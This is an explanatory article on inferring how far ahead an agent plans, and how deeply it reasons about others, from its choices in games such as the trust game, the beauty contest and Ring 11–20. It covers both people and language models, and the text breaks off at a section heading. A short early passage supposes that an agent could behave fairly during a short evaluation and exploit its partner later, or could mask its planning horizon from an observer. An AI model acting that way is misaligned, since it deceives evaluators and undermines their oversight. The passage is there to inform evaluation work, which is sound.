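# Inferring how far ahead an AI agent is planning from its observed behaviour

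## What is being measured, and what it is confused with

An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences it considers when choosing what to do now. The agent can be a person, a chess program or a language model working through a task. An outside observer sees the agent's choices and must infer the horizon from them. Behavioural economists, who study how people decide in games and markets, and computational psychiatrists, who fit mathematical models of decision-making to patients' behaviour, developed methods for inferring it in humans. Researchers have since begun to apply these methods to AI agents.

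Planning depth is hard to infer from behaviour because agents that plan different distances ahead can make the same move. In one puzzle, a player has to trace a path across a grid from a starting point, collecting eight gems without passing through the same point twice. A greedy player always moves to the nearest gem and thinks no further. Another player works out a route through all eight gems, and if the nearest gem comes first on that route, both players make the same opening move. On some boards the greedy player will also finish the puzzle, and on others it will run into a dead end a few gems later. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used both kinds of board, so that some demanded a plan several gems long and others did not. As the paper notes, planning depth has no single agreed definition. The paper counts from 1, for the gem the player is about to collect, while work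 on repeated games usually counts from 0.

### The planning horizon in a repeated game

*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) defines the planning horizon exactly for the trust game, which two people play over ten rounds. In each round, one player, the investor, receives 20 units of money and may send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The trustee then returns all, some or none of the tripled sum, and the investor learns the amount before the next round. Both players know all the rules. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee holds 60, and an even split leaves each of them with 30. If the investor sends nothing, the investor keeps the 20 and the trustee gets nothing.

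An agent choosing in round t gives each available action a value, Q, by adding up the rewards it expects to follow:

Q = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^P·r(t+P)

Here r(t) is the expected reward in the present round, r(t+1) the expected reward in the next one, and so on. γ is the discount factor, which can be left at 1 for now. P is the planning horizon, the last future step included in the sum. An agent with P = 2 in round 3 considers rounds 3, 4 and 5, but not round 6. With P = 0 the sum contains only the first term, and the agent is myopic, meaning that it acts only on the immediate value of each option. The sum also stops at the end of the game, so an agent with P = 7 in round 8 counts only rounds 8, 9 and 10.

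Evaluators of AI systems have a practical reason to measure how far ahead an agent plans, because a long-sighted agent can accept a loss now for a gain later, which makes its good conduct in a short test weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards. Suppose an investor sends all 20 units every round until the trustee once keeps everything, and sends nothing after that. A trustee that cares only about money and has P = 0 compares 60 with 30, keeps the 60 in round 1, and ends the game with 60. With P = 1, the same trustee compares 60 now and nothing next round with 30 now and up to 60 next round, so it prefers to share. It shares in each of the first nine rounds, keeps everything in the tenth, and ends with 330. An evaluator who stopped watching after round 5 would have seen a fair partner. Some of the long-horizon trustees that Hula and colleagues simulated behaved roughly this way, returning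 more than a fair share early on and exploiting the investor later. A long horizon does not prove bad intent, since in the same simulations pairs of fair-minded players built up cooperation faster when they planned further ahead.

An agent that knows someone is estimating its planning horizon could also mask it by choosing as a shorter-sighted agent would, so that the observer underestimates the horizon.

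### Depth of reasoning about others

Depth of reasoning, or level k, is the number of layers of belief about other players that a player reasons through ("they think that I think"), not the number of steps in time.

The standard game for studying it is the beauty contest. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual account, in which a level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level 1 and guesses about 22. In a variant called a cognitive hierarchy, each player assumes the others reason at a mixture of lower levels. A level-2 player in this variant who expects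 two level-0 players for every three level-1 players predicts an average of 40 and guesses about 27.

The contest ends with the guess, so there are no later steps to plan, and players with P = 0 and P = 50 would write down the same number. The gem puzzle is the opposite case because it can require a long plan but involves no one to reason about.

In the trust game, both quantities matter and they interact. Hula and colleagues proved that planning ahead can help a trustee only if it believes its actions can change how the investor behaves. They therefore estimated k and P separately for each player. Their levels are numbered slightly differently from those in the beauty contest. A level-0 player already tries to work out what kind of partner it faces, and a player that doesn't is at level −1.

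### Discounting

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.7, a reward three steps away counts for 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third of its full value. People often call an agent "short-sighted" whether it discounts heavily or plans only a few steps ahead, and the two kinds of agent can easily make the same choice.

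Two agents can each choose between 10 now and 20 in three steps' time. The first, with P = 2 and no discounting, takes the 10 because the later payment falls outside its sum. The second, with P = 7 and γ = 0.7, also takes the 10, because it values the later 20 at about 7. If the later payment rises to 40, the second agent values it at nearly 14 and waits. The first agent still takes the 10, and would do so however large the later payment was.

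Hula and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 1 for every player, which keeps the model manageable. But if a real player discounts future rewards, the model has no parameter for this and may underestimate how far ahead the player plans. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* used separate tests for planning and inter-temporal choice, which is the trade-off between sooner and later rewards.

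### Look-ahead in a board game

Look-ahead depth is how many moves deep a player searches in a game. One move by one player is called a ply. A chess player searching ahead thinks of a candidate move, imagines the opponent's reply and an answer to that reply, then judges the resulting position and uses that judgement to pick a move. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measures this depth in four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The paper uses a computer model of a player that builds a tree of possible continuations, and defines planning depth as the length of the line in that tree along which both sides make their best moves.

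This is the measure most similar to P, and in a board game it is often the best available substitute, but the units differ. Four plies cover the player's present move, a reply, the player's next move and another reply. If a step means one full exchange, as in the trust game, four plies make up the present step and one future step, so P = 1.

A harder problem is that a player can search a line without acting on it. Someone might follow a variation six plies deep and then pick the move that looked best at first glance. This matters for language models, many of which write a reasoning trace before answering. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, reconstructed the tree of moves that models considered in such traces. The depth of that tree does not show whether its deep part influences the move, which they tested separately.

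A move can also look far-sighted when the agent has hardly searched at all. A chess player who searches a single ply and takes a queen is relying on the knowledge that queens win games later on. The learned value of the queen already reflects those later consequences, so the player doesn't have to search for them. A stored policy, which is a learned mapping from situations to actions, involves no looking ahead at the time of choice. According to one long-standing theory of chess expertise, such a policy plays a large role in human play, because experts remember typical configurations of pieces together with the moves that usually suit them.

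### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a different kind of "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage. A notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. An agent could conceivably do much of that work by fixing whichever error is in front of it, with a P close to zero.

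The phrase "planning horizon" has a second technical use. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses it for the number of upcoming tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) that a researcher can predict from the model's internal activity. That number concerns the text the model is about to produce, whereas P concerns the consequences the model weighs.

### From choices to an estimate

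Neither people nor language models choose with perfect consistency, so a model of their choices must allow for noise. Researchers usually use the softmax choice rule, under which an agent picks better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the option's value and β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option.

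Suppose a trustee values keeping the money at 21 and sharing it at 18. Hula and colleagues set β to 1/3. The difference of 3 multiplied by 1/3 is 1, and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the trustee keeps the money about 2.7 times as often as it shares it, or 73% of the time. At β = 1, it would keep the money 95% of the time.

Fitting a model to choices by likelihood means calculating how probable each possible setting of the model makes the agent's actual choices, then picking the setting that makes them most probable. Suppose the values above belong to a trustee with P = 0. A trustee with P = 2 also counts what generosity will bring in over the next two rounds. If this raises the value of sharing to 27 and leaves keeping at 21, this trustee shares 88% of the time. Suppose an observer then sees share, share, share, keep over four rounds, with the values held constant for simplicity. Under P = 0, the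 probability of that sequence is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.014. Under P = 2, it is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.08. The longer horizon makes the observed play nearly six times as probable, and the single selfish choice does not rule it out.

That does not make P = 2 six times as likely to be true, because the calculation compares only the candidates the researcher wrote down, and one of them will come out best even if all of them are wrong. Comparing the model with pure chance gives some protection against this. Researchers usually report the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower score means a better fit. In the trust game, Hula and colleagues grouped each player's options into five, and choosing among five options at random for ten rounds scores 16.1. They did not trust the estimated parameters unless the model scored significantly better than that on average.

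A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Some quantities are not identifiable, so more data will not always help. Doubling every value in the softmax rule and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale of the values and the amount of noise cannot both be inferred from choices alone. Chen and colleagues left the noise parameter out of their model of board-game moves for this reason. Different planning horizons can also produce the same choices. Against the unforgiving investor described earlier, money-minded trustees with P = 1 and P = 7 would make the same ten choices if they chose without noise.

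The standard safeguard is parameter recovery, which means simulating agents with known settings, running the fitting method on their choices, and checking that it returns those settings. Hula and colleagues call this a minimal requirement, and it also tests whether ten rounds of play are enough to estimate anything. If the method often estimated P = 2 for simulated agents with P = 7, an estimate of 2 for a real agent would be unreliable. The check covers only agents that choose the way the model assumes, which may exclude an agent that runs on a stored policy or hides how far ahead it plans.

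## Reading depth of reasoning from a guess in the beauty contest

The beauty contest is a good first test of depth of reasoning because each player makes a single choice and a short formula converts that choice into a level. On the usual account, level-0 guesses average 50 and each further level multiplies the guess by 2/3. Solving for the level gives

k = ln(guess / 50) / ln(2/3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. People's guesses average about 37, which converts to a level of about 0.7. Language models have often guessed lower. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the guesses that Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) collected from five models for *Strategizing with AI* at around 18, which converts to 2.5.

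A player's level is the number of times they multiply by 2/3, so a fractional level usually means that the group is a mixture. If half a group guesses 50 and the other half guesses 22.2, the average guess is 36.1 and the formula gives a level of 0.8. But half the players are at level 0 and half are at level 2, so the average level is 1. Converting the average guess of a mixed group always understates its average level, because guesses get closer together as levels rise. It is safer to convert each guess separately and look at the spread.

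The formula also fails for a guess of zero, where it gives an infinite level. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses it, no one can do better by switching. A player can notice this directly and guess zero without working through any levels of reasoning.

### When players expect a mixture

The formula treats everyone else as exactly one level below the player. In a cognitive hierarchy, where players expect a mixture of lower levels, the researcher also needs the share of players at each level. Researchers usually assume a Poisson distribution, which has its average as its only parameter. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) found that an average level of 1.5 fitted data from many games. At that average, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

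| Level | Guess if all others are one level below | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy averaging 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A guess of 23.9 is level 3 in the cognitive hierarchy but only level 1.8 by the simple formula. The guesses in the right-hand column never fall below about 22.3, however deeply the player reasons, because a deep reasoner in this model knows that many of the others are shallow. So a guess of 18 doesn't match any level in this model. Someone who guesses 18 must expect the others to average about 27, but in this population they average 33.5.

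The human average also gets a different level under each method. The simple formula puts a group that averages 36.7 at level 0.8, while a cognitive hierarchy reproduces the same average with a mean level of about 1.1. Both numbers are valid, but levels can't be compared between papers that use different methods.

### What people guess

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the experiment that later work uses as its reference point. Students played in groups of 15 to 18. Their mean guess was 36.73 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 27.05 when it was half the average. The formula gives a level of 0.8 for the first mean and, with 1/2 in place of 2/3, 0.9 for the second. Nobody in these sessions chose 0, and only 6% guessed below 10.

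Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, where 72 students at the University of Virginia guessed 36.56 on average. To see how the students reached their guesses, the researchers put them in teams of two. Each student suggested a guess and wrote one message to persuade their partner, before reading anything the partner had written. Research assistants then read the messages without seeing the guesses, and recorded the lowest level of reasoning that fitted each message and the number the reasoning started from.

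This method does not need the formula, so it offers a partial check on the formula. The assistants, who saw the guesses at a later stage, placed eleven of the 72 students firmly at level 0. Those students' guesses averaged 49.82, almost exactly what the standard account assumes, though they varied widely. The starting points in the other students' messages fitted the assumption less well.

### The starting point changes the answer

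Of the 72 students, 35 gave a starting point, and these averaged 57.57 rather than 50. The average was 55.28 in the experiment that Wang and colleagues were replicating. They suggest that seeing the fraction 2/3 in the rules raises people's starting points. An average guess of 36.56 is level 0.8 from a starting point of 50 and level 1.1 from a starting point of 57.57.

The uncertainty can be larger with language models. Teo gave the contest to six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described 18 players and a target of 0.6667 times the average. Teo ran 30 copies of a model in each setting and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation.

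From an anchor of 50, the largest model's 44.44 is level 0.3, which would make it one of the shallowest in the family. From an anchor of 100, it is exactly level 2, since 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.44. Starting from 100 is sensible because the average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7 and no guess above that makes sense. If everyone sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4. A player who stops there has taken two steps of reasoning about the others. Eight of the students in Virginia ruled out guesses in this way. Teo published no reasoning from the 32B model to show whether it did the same, but the exact match makes explanations such as random noise unlikely.

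| Guess | Level from 50 | Level from 57.57 | Level from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 36.73 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Teo's 32B model, 44.44 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Alekseenko's models, about 18 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Doubling the anchor adds 1.7 levels to every estimate of reasoning depth. If all the players share an anchor, their ranking stays the same, but a comparison between a person who starts from 50 and a model that starts from 100 means little.

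Some evidence suggests that models start from the midpoint. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) changed the range to 0–200 and asked four smaller Qwen 2.5 models to predict the average before choosing. In the first round, three predicted 100, the midpoint, and the smallest model predicted 150. Asking for a prediction takes little effort and lets evaluators measure the anchor instead of assuming it, though a model's stated prediction may not be what drives its choice.

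### What language models guess

Alekseenko and colleagues told each model who its opponents were and collected 50 answers in each of sixteen versions of the game. In the version based on Nagel's two-thirds contest, GPT-4o mini's average guess was 22.24 (level 2.0, counting from an anchor of 50), GPT-4o's was 22.01 (level 2.0), Claude Sonnet 4's was 16.22 (level 2.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 14.86 (level 3.0) and Llama 4 Maverick's was 2.80 (level 7.1). All five averages were below the human average. Newer models have since replaced these five.

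Llama's 7.1 probably doesn't mean seven steps of reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the explanations the models gave with their answers. Across all sixteen versions, 396 of Llama's 800 explanations repeated the reasoning indefinitely to arrive at 0, and another 91 stated that 0 was the equilibrium. One would expect an average of 2.80 from many zeros and a few ordinary guesses.

AI agents do not always guess lower than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* had several types of model-based agent play one another and placed their reasoning between levels 0 and 1, below the usual human results.

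Teo mainly claims that each model plays at a fixed level, which it recalls for that type of game instead of working it out. Teo also argues that larger models play at higher levels. With the 3B and 32B models excluded, guesses fell steadily with model size at three of the five temperatures, but the order was imperfect at the lowest and highest. This is weak evidence because only four models remain, and they would fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24, hence the reported p-value of 0.042.

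A low guess can occur without deep reasoning. Teo ran the 3B model with its weights stored at three numerical precisions, and it guessed about 0.91 at four bits, 44.51 at eight bits and 39.16 at sixteen. The formula converts these guesses to reasoning levels of 9.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Coarser rounding of the weights does not make a model reason nine steps further, and Teo treats the four-bit guess as an artefact.

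Teo also found that each model's guesses clustered at one or two points, while people's guesses were spread over several levels of reasoning. Raising the temperature only widened the clusters. A researcher therefore learns much less from thirty copies of one model than from thirty people.

### Expectations and ability

A very capable player should not guess 0 against ordinary people. In a group like Nagel's, two-thirds of the average is about 24.5, so a player who predicted the group perfectly would guess that number, and the formula would give them a level of 1.8. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models on this principle by having them play against records of human games. A model that always answers 0 would usually lose, even though the formula would give it infinite depth.

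A guess therefore depends on both how far the player can reason and what it expects of the others. The same person can guess differently when only the opponents change. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people playing for money guessed lower against language models than against other participants. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, found something similar when the opponents were people with AI advice. Their subjects overestimated the AI and reasoned at higher levels in response.

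Ebrahimi and colleagues contrast two explanations economists have for such shifts. In Alaoui and Penta's 2016 model, a player weighs the benefit of another step of reasoning against the effort it takes, so its depth responds to the stakes and to what it knows about the opponent. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead hold depth fixed and change which opponents the player sees. Suppose a level-3 player belongs to the population averaging 1.5 in the table above, but sees other players half as often for each level they are below its own. It then behaves as if the population averaged 3, and its guess drops from 23.9 to 20.6 even though its depth of reasoning hasn't changed.

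Language models also change their guesses when their opponents are described differently. In the 18-player game, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 23.32 on average against first-year economics students and 7.38 against the audience of a game theory conference, which correspond to levels 1.9 and 4.7. The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so Gemini may have guessed lower because it expected cleverer opponents or because it was playing the part of a cleverer person.

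In the two-player version of the game, the best guess doesn't depend on what a player expects the other to do. Two-thirds of the average is a third of the sum, and the lower number is always closer to it. Choosing 0 can therefore never lose, and a player can't justify a higher guess by pointing to a naive opponent. Against economics students, the five models' average guesses still ranged from 18.66 to 25.96, and none of their explanations identified 0 as the choice that can't lose. People do badly too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 10% of students and 37% of a professional audience chose 0.

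In larger groups, asking a player to predict the average separates what it expects of the others from how well it can reason. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi set the target at half the average, so a player should choose well below the average it predicts. Their 1.5B model often chose a number above its own prediction, which is a mistake whatever it believed about its opponents. A high guess that follows correctly from a high prediction shows only that the player expected the others to reason little.

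### Whether a level carries over to other games

An estimate of reasoning depth from the beauty contest may not predict behaviour in other games, because depth of reasoning may not be a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested people on two families of games. According to Alekseenko and colleagues' summary, sophistication varied between the families.

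The same seems to hold for models. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used likelihood to fit levels from 0 to 3 to the choices of six models in fifteen two-player games, each a small table of payoffs. GPT-4o's estimated level was 1.1 under the level-k model and 1.2 under the cognitive hierarchy model, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.7 and 0.6. In the beauty contest, both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were at about level 2.

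The choice of reasoning model also affected the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average level of the six under level-k, at 1.13, but came third under the cognitive hierarchy, at 0.75. Showing GPT-4o mini the history of earlier rounds raised its level-k average from 0.74 to 1.03, while letting it discuss the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model, lowered it to 0.30.

Some of these differences come from the games. In a prisoner's dilemma, one of the fifteen, betraying the other player gives a higher score whatever that player does. Every level from 1 upwards therefore betrays, so the choice doesn't show which of those levels a model is using. A model that cooperates out of something like fairness also looks like a level-0 player choosing at random. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses the first problem with games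 in which different levels make different choices, up to a depth of 10.

### Recall of a famous game

The beauty contest appears in many textbooks and papers, so a language model's training data probably includes the game, its equilibrium and the typical human guesses. A model that answers 22 may have reasoned two steps, or it may have reproduced a number that often appears alongside descriptions of the game.

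The simplest check is to change the wording. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, and separately turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. They concluded that the overall patterns survived, but the levels were less stable. With synonyms alone, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds contest rose from 22.24 to 33.52, which lowered it from level 2 to level 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 14.86 to 7.46, which raised it from level 3.0 to level 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4's average barely changed. In the television version, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0 in ten of the sixteen scenarios.

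Rewording the game leaves its solution unchanged, so a model that recognises the game can still recall the answer. A stronger check changes the rules so that the remembered answer is wrong. If the target were four-thirds of the average, for instance, level 1 would guess 66.7 and level 2 would guess 88.9. A model that answered 22 or 0 would reveal that it was recalling an answer to the original game. The five models passed some milder checks of this sort. All of them guessed lower when the fraction was 1/2 than when it was 2/3, and higher when the target depended on the largest number instead of the average, which shows that they were not reciting one fixed number. But researchers published human results for these variants in the 1990s, so the models could also have learned the direction of each change.

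Researchers can also change something that a reasoning player should ignore. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a different game, where 50 agents decided whether to pay an announced price to join a project that became more valuable as more agents joined. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the order of past prices should make no difference. The researchers gave agents running on GPT-5 the same six prices in different orders and measured how far the number joining was from the equilibrium.

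When joining depended strongly on what others did and prices rose steadily, six rounds of history cut the typical error from 11.1 agents to 5.2. When prices jumped up and down by shrinking amounts, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9, about the same as in a separate test without history. The paper concludes that the agents were extending trends more than reasoning about one another. The result for steady prices fits that conclusion, but two other results weaken the case for it. The errors already differed between the price orderings without history, so history can't explain that difference. In a second jumping sequence, where the swings grew and the agents depended less on one another, history cut the error from 17.2 to 4.3.

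### Repeating the contest

A single guess gives no direct information about the planning horizon, and neither do guesses over several rounds, though they can look far-sighted. Nagel's students lowered their guesses from round to round, and so did the larger models that Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi tested. A player can do this without considering any future round, by guessing two-thirds of the last average each time, going from 36.7 to 24.5 to 16.3. Planning ahead would help only if a guess now could change what the others do later. In a group of 18, a player who raises its guess by 18 raises the average by 1, so even a player with a long horizon has little reason to guess differently from a myopic one.

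## Choosing a game in which each depth gives a different move

A guess of 44.44 in the beauty contest can mean level 0.3 or level 2, depending on the starting point the researcher assumes. Choosing a better game removes some of this ambiguity. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar state that a game can reveal depth up to level K only if every level from 0 to K leads to a different action.

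Let a(0) be the action of a level-0 player, and let a(k) be the best reply to a(k−1). The game is suitable if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different, a property Zhang and Sarkar call level-K distinguishability. If two levels share an action, the level is not identifiable, even if the game is repeated.

Their example of a failure is a simplified version of a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply language models reason. Two players divide a pool of items by each naming the items they want. If the claims are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Suppose the pool holds five books and three hats, and a level-0 player claims four books and one hat. A level-1 player claims the remaining one book and two hats. A level-2 player responds to that claim by asking for the other four books and one hat, the same claim as level 0. Every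 even level makes this claim, so a deep reasoner can make the same move as a player who never thought about the opponent.

In any game with a limited number of actions, two depths must eventually give the same action, so the number of actions limits the depth the game can measure. This happens even in the beauty contest if players must choose whole numbers, because the guesses for levels 9 and 10 both round to 1.

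### From the 11–20 game to Ring 11–20

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game, described in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, that makes a player's level of reasoning easy to infer from their request. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. A level-0 player ignores the other player and requests 20, so a level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. A level-10 player expects the other to request 11, can't go lower, and so requests 20.

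Each level needs its own action, but a player can choose an action without doing the reasoning that level implies. Of the 108 students who played this version, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice as undercutting. Another 20% asked for 11 to 16 and often said they had guessed. No one who asked for 15 or less described five or more steps of reasoning. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) uses the same game to test language models and assigns a level to every request down to 11, so a model that picked 11 for some unrelated reason would count as level 9.

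The 11–20 game also has a shortcut. Players at each level ask for one shekel less than players at the level below, so a model can find the level-8 answer by subtracting 8 from 20, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Zhang and Sarkar designed Ring 11–20 to expose this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns the chosen number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number and another 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-k player believes that both neighbours are at level k−1.

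A level-0 player chooses 20, the largest number. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and chooses 17, which pays 17 + 10 = 27. A level-2 player expects 17 and chooses 14, and a level-3 player expects 14 and chooses 11. A level-4 player expects 11 but chooses 18 instead of undercutting again. Choosing 8 would pay only 8 + 10 = 18, and choosing 20 would pay 20 with no bonus, but 18 is exactly 7 more than 11, so it earns the smaller bonus and pays 21.

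| Level | Number expected from both neighbours | Best choice | Payoff if the belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

Level 10 makes the same choice as level 0, so the game separates levels 0 to 9.

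A model that noticed the first three drops and kept subtracting 3 would choose 8, 5 and 2 at levels 4, 5 and 6. No level chooses any of these numbers, so the researcher wouldn't mistake them for deep reasoning. However, the sequence still has a rule, because each level moves three places back around a circle of the numbers from 11 to 20. A model that worked out one jump could spot this rule and skip the remaining steps.

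### Four models with a known opponent

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on Ring 11–20 and three two-player games:

- In a modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for undercutting by exactly 2, or 8 for undercutting by exactly 1. The levels request 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50, so the answers to the published game no longer work.
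- In an all-pay auction, players bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. The levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- In the Nash demand game, players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, and then 9.

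The opponents were at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers were at levels 1 to 10. The prompt described the opponent's level in one condition, and in the other the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which it could look up. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first for the description condition and then for the history condition. The history figures come from the least noisy of three settings.

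| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

With a description, three of the models were usually right, even at depths far beyond three steps, which people rarely exceed. Qwen and DeepSeek did almost as well in Ring 11–20 as in the other games, so they can't have been just subtracting a constant. The Ring figures exclude the deepest target, where the correct answer, 20, is also the level-0 choice. The models answered 20 in 230 of those 320 trials across both conditions, and nobody can tell from that answer alone how they reached it.

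Sonnet 4.6 scored far lower, but its answers were within one level of the target in 91% to 100% of trials. Its individual steps were mostly correct, but at targets above level 4 it consistently stopped one level short. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, it would expect a level-5 opponent to request 62 instead of 60, and so reply with 60 instead of the correct 58.

The prompt's wording, rather than greater depth, may have caused the error. For the first four targets, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary language, for instance as someone who assumes "you are a basic strategist". From the fifth target on, which is also where Sonnet began to fall short, the prompt only named the opponent's level, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

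Zhang and Sarkar also used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extract from each reasoning trace what the player expected its opponent to do. These expectations and the final actions implied the same level at almost every depth. The comparison left out trials in which the expectation or the action was unclear, so it probably overstates the agreement.

### Inferring the level from past moves

When the models had to infer the opponent's level from its history, accuracy fell below 3% in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring depth from play is much harder for models than following a description. But their scoring may explain much of the drop. The opponents chose their moves with some randomness, and the study counted only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct. A different reply can earn more against an opponent that often makes other moves.

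For example, the study counted a demand of 18 as correct against a level-1 opponent in the Nash demand game, because that opponent's most likely demand is 19. But under the study's own noise formula, the opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands less. A demand of 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that made the more profitable demand would have been marked wrong. In the all-pay auction, the best bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, but the study counted only 2 as correct.

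The results fit this explanation. Allowing an error of one level raises accuracy in the auction from 10–18% to 77–90%, but it barely helps in the Nash demand game, where the most profitable demand can be several levels away. Other mistakes could produce the same pattern, and telling them apart would require the individual answers, which Zhang and Sarkar released.

The same problem affects the extremes of the scale. At the deepest target in the modified 11–20 game, the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials, where the expected request was 50. Requesting 70 was the better choice, though Zhang and Sarkar describe it as falling back to the level-0 answer. Requesting 50 earns more only if the opponent requests 52 more than five times in six (about 83%), and under the noise formula the probability of that request is about 76%. At the other end, the level-0 opponents' histories were random numbers.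 The best bid against random bids in the auction is 10, but the study counted only 1 as correct.

### Depth a model can execute and depth it chooses

Zhang and Sarkar told or showed the models which level to respond to. Their experiment therefore measures how deeply the models can reason, which may differ from how deeply they reason when no level is given. A model that answers correctly against a level-7 opponent might still reason only one or two steps ahead against an opponent it knows nothing about. Teo's Qwen models received no such instruction and had to choose a level themselves.

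People also sometimes reason less deeply than they can. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) had 293 students in Taiwan play against computer players described as fully rational, and also against the recorded choices of other students. In a two-player guessing game, 30% reached the highest measurable level against the computers, but 16% did against the recorded choices. Some students who seemed to reason shallowly against other people could evidently reason further. An evaluator could run the same comparison on a model by changing only the description of its opponent.

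### Kneeland's ring games

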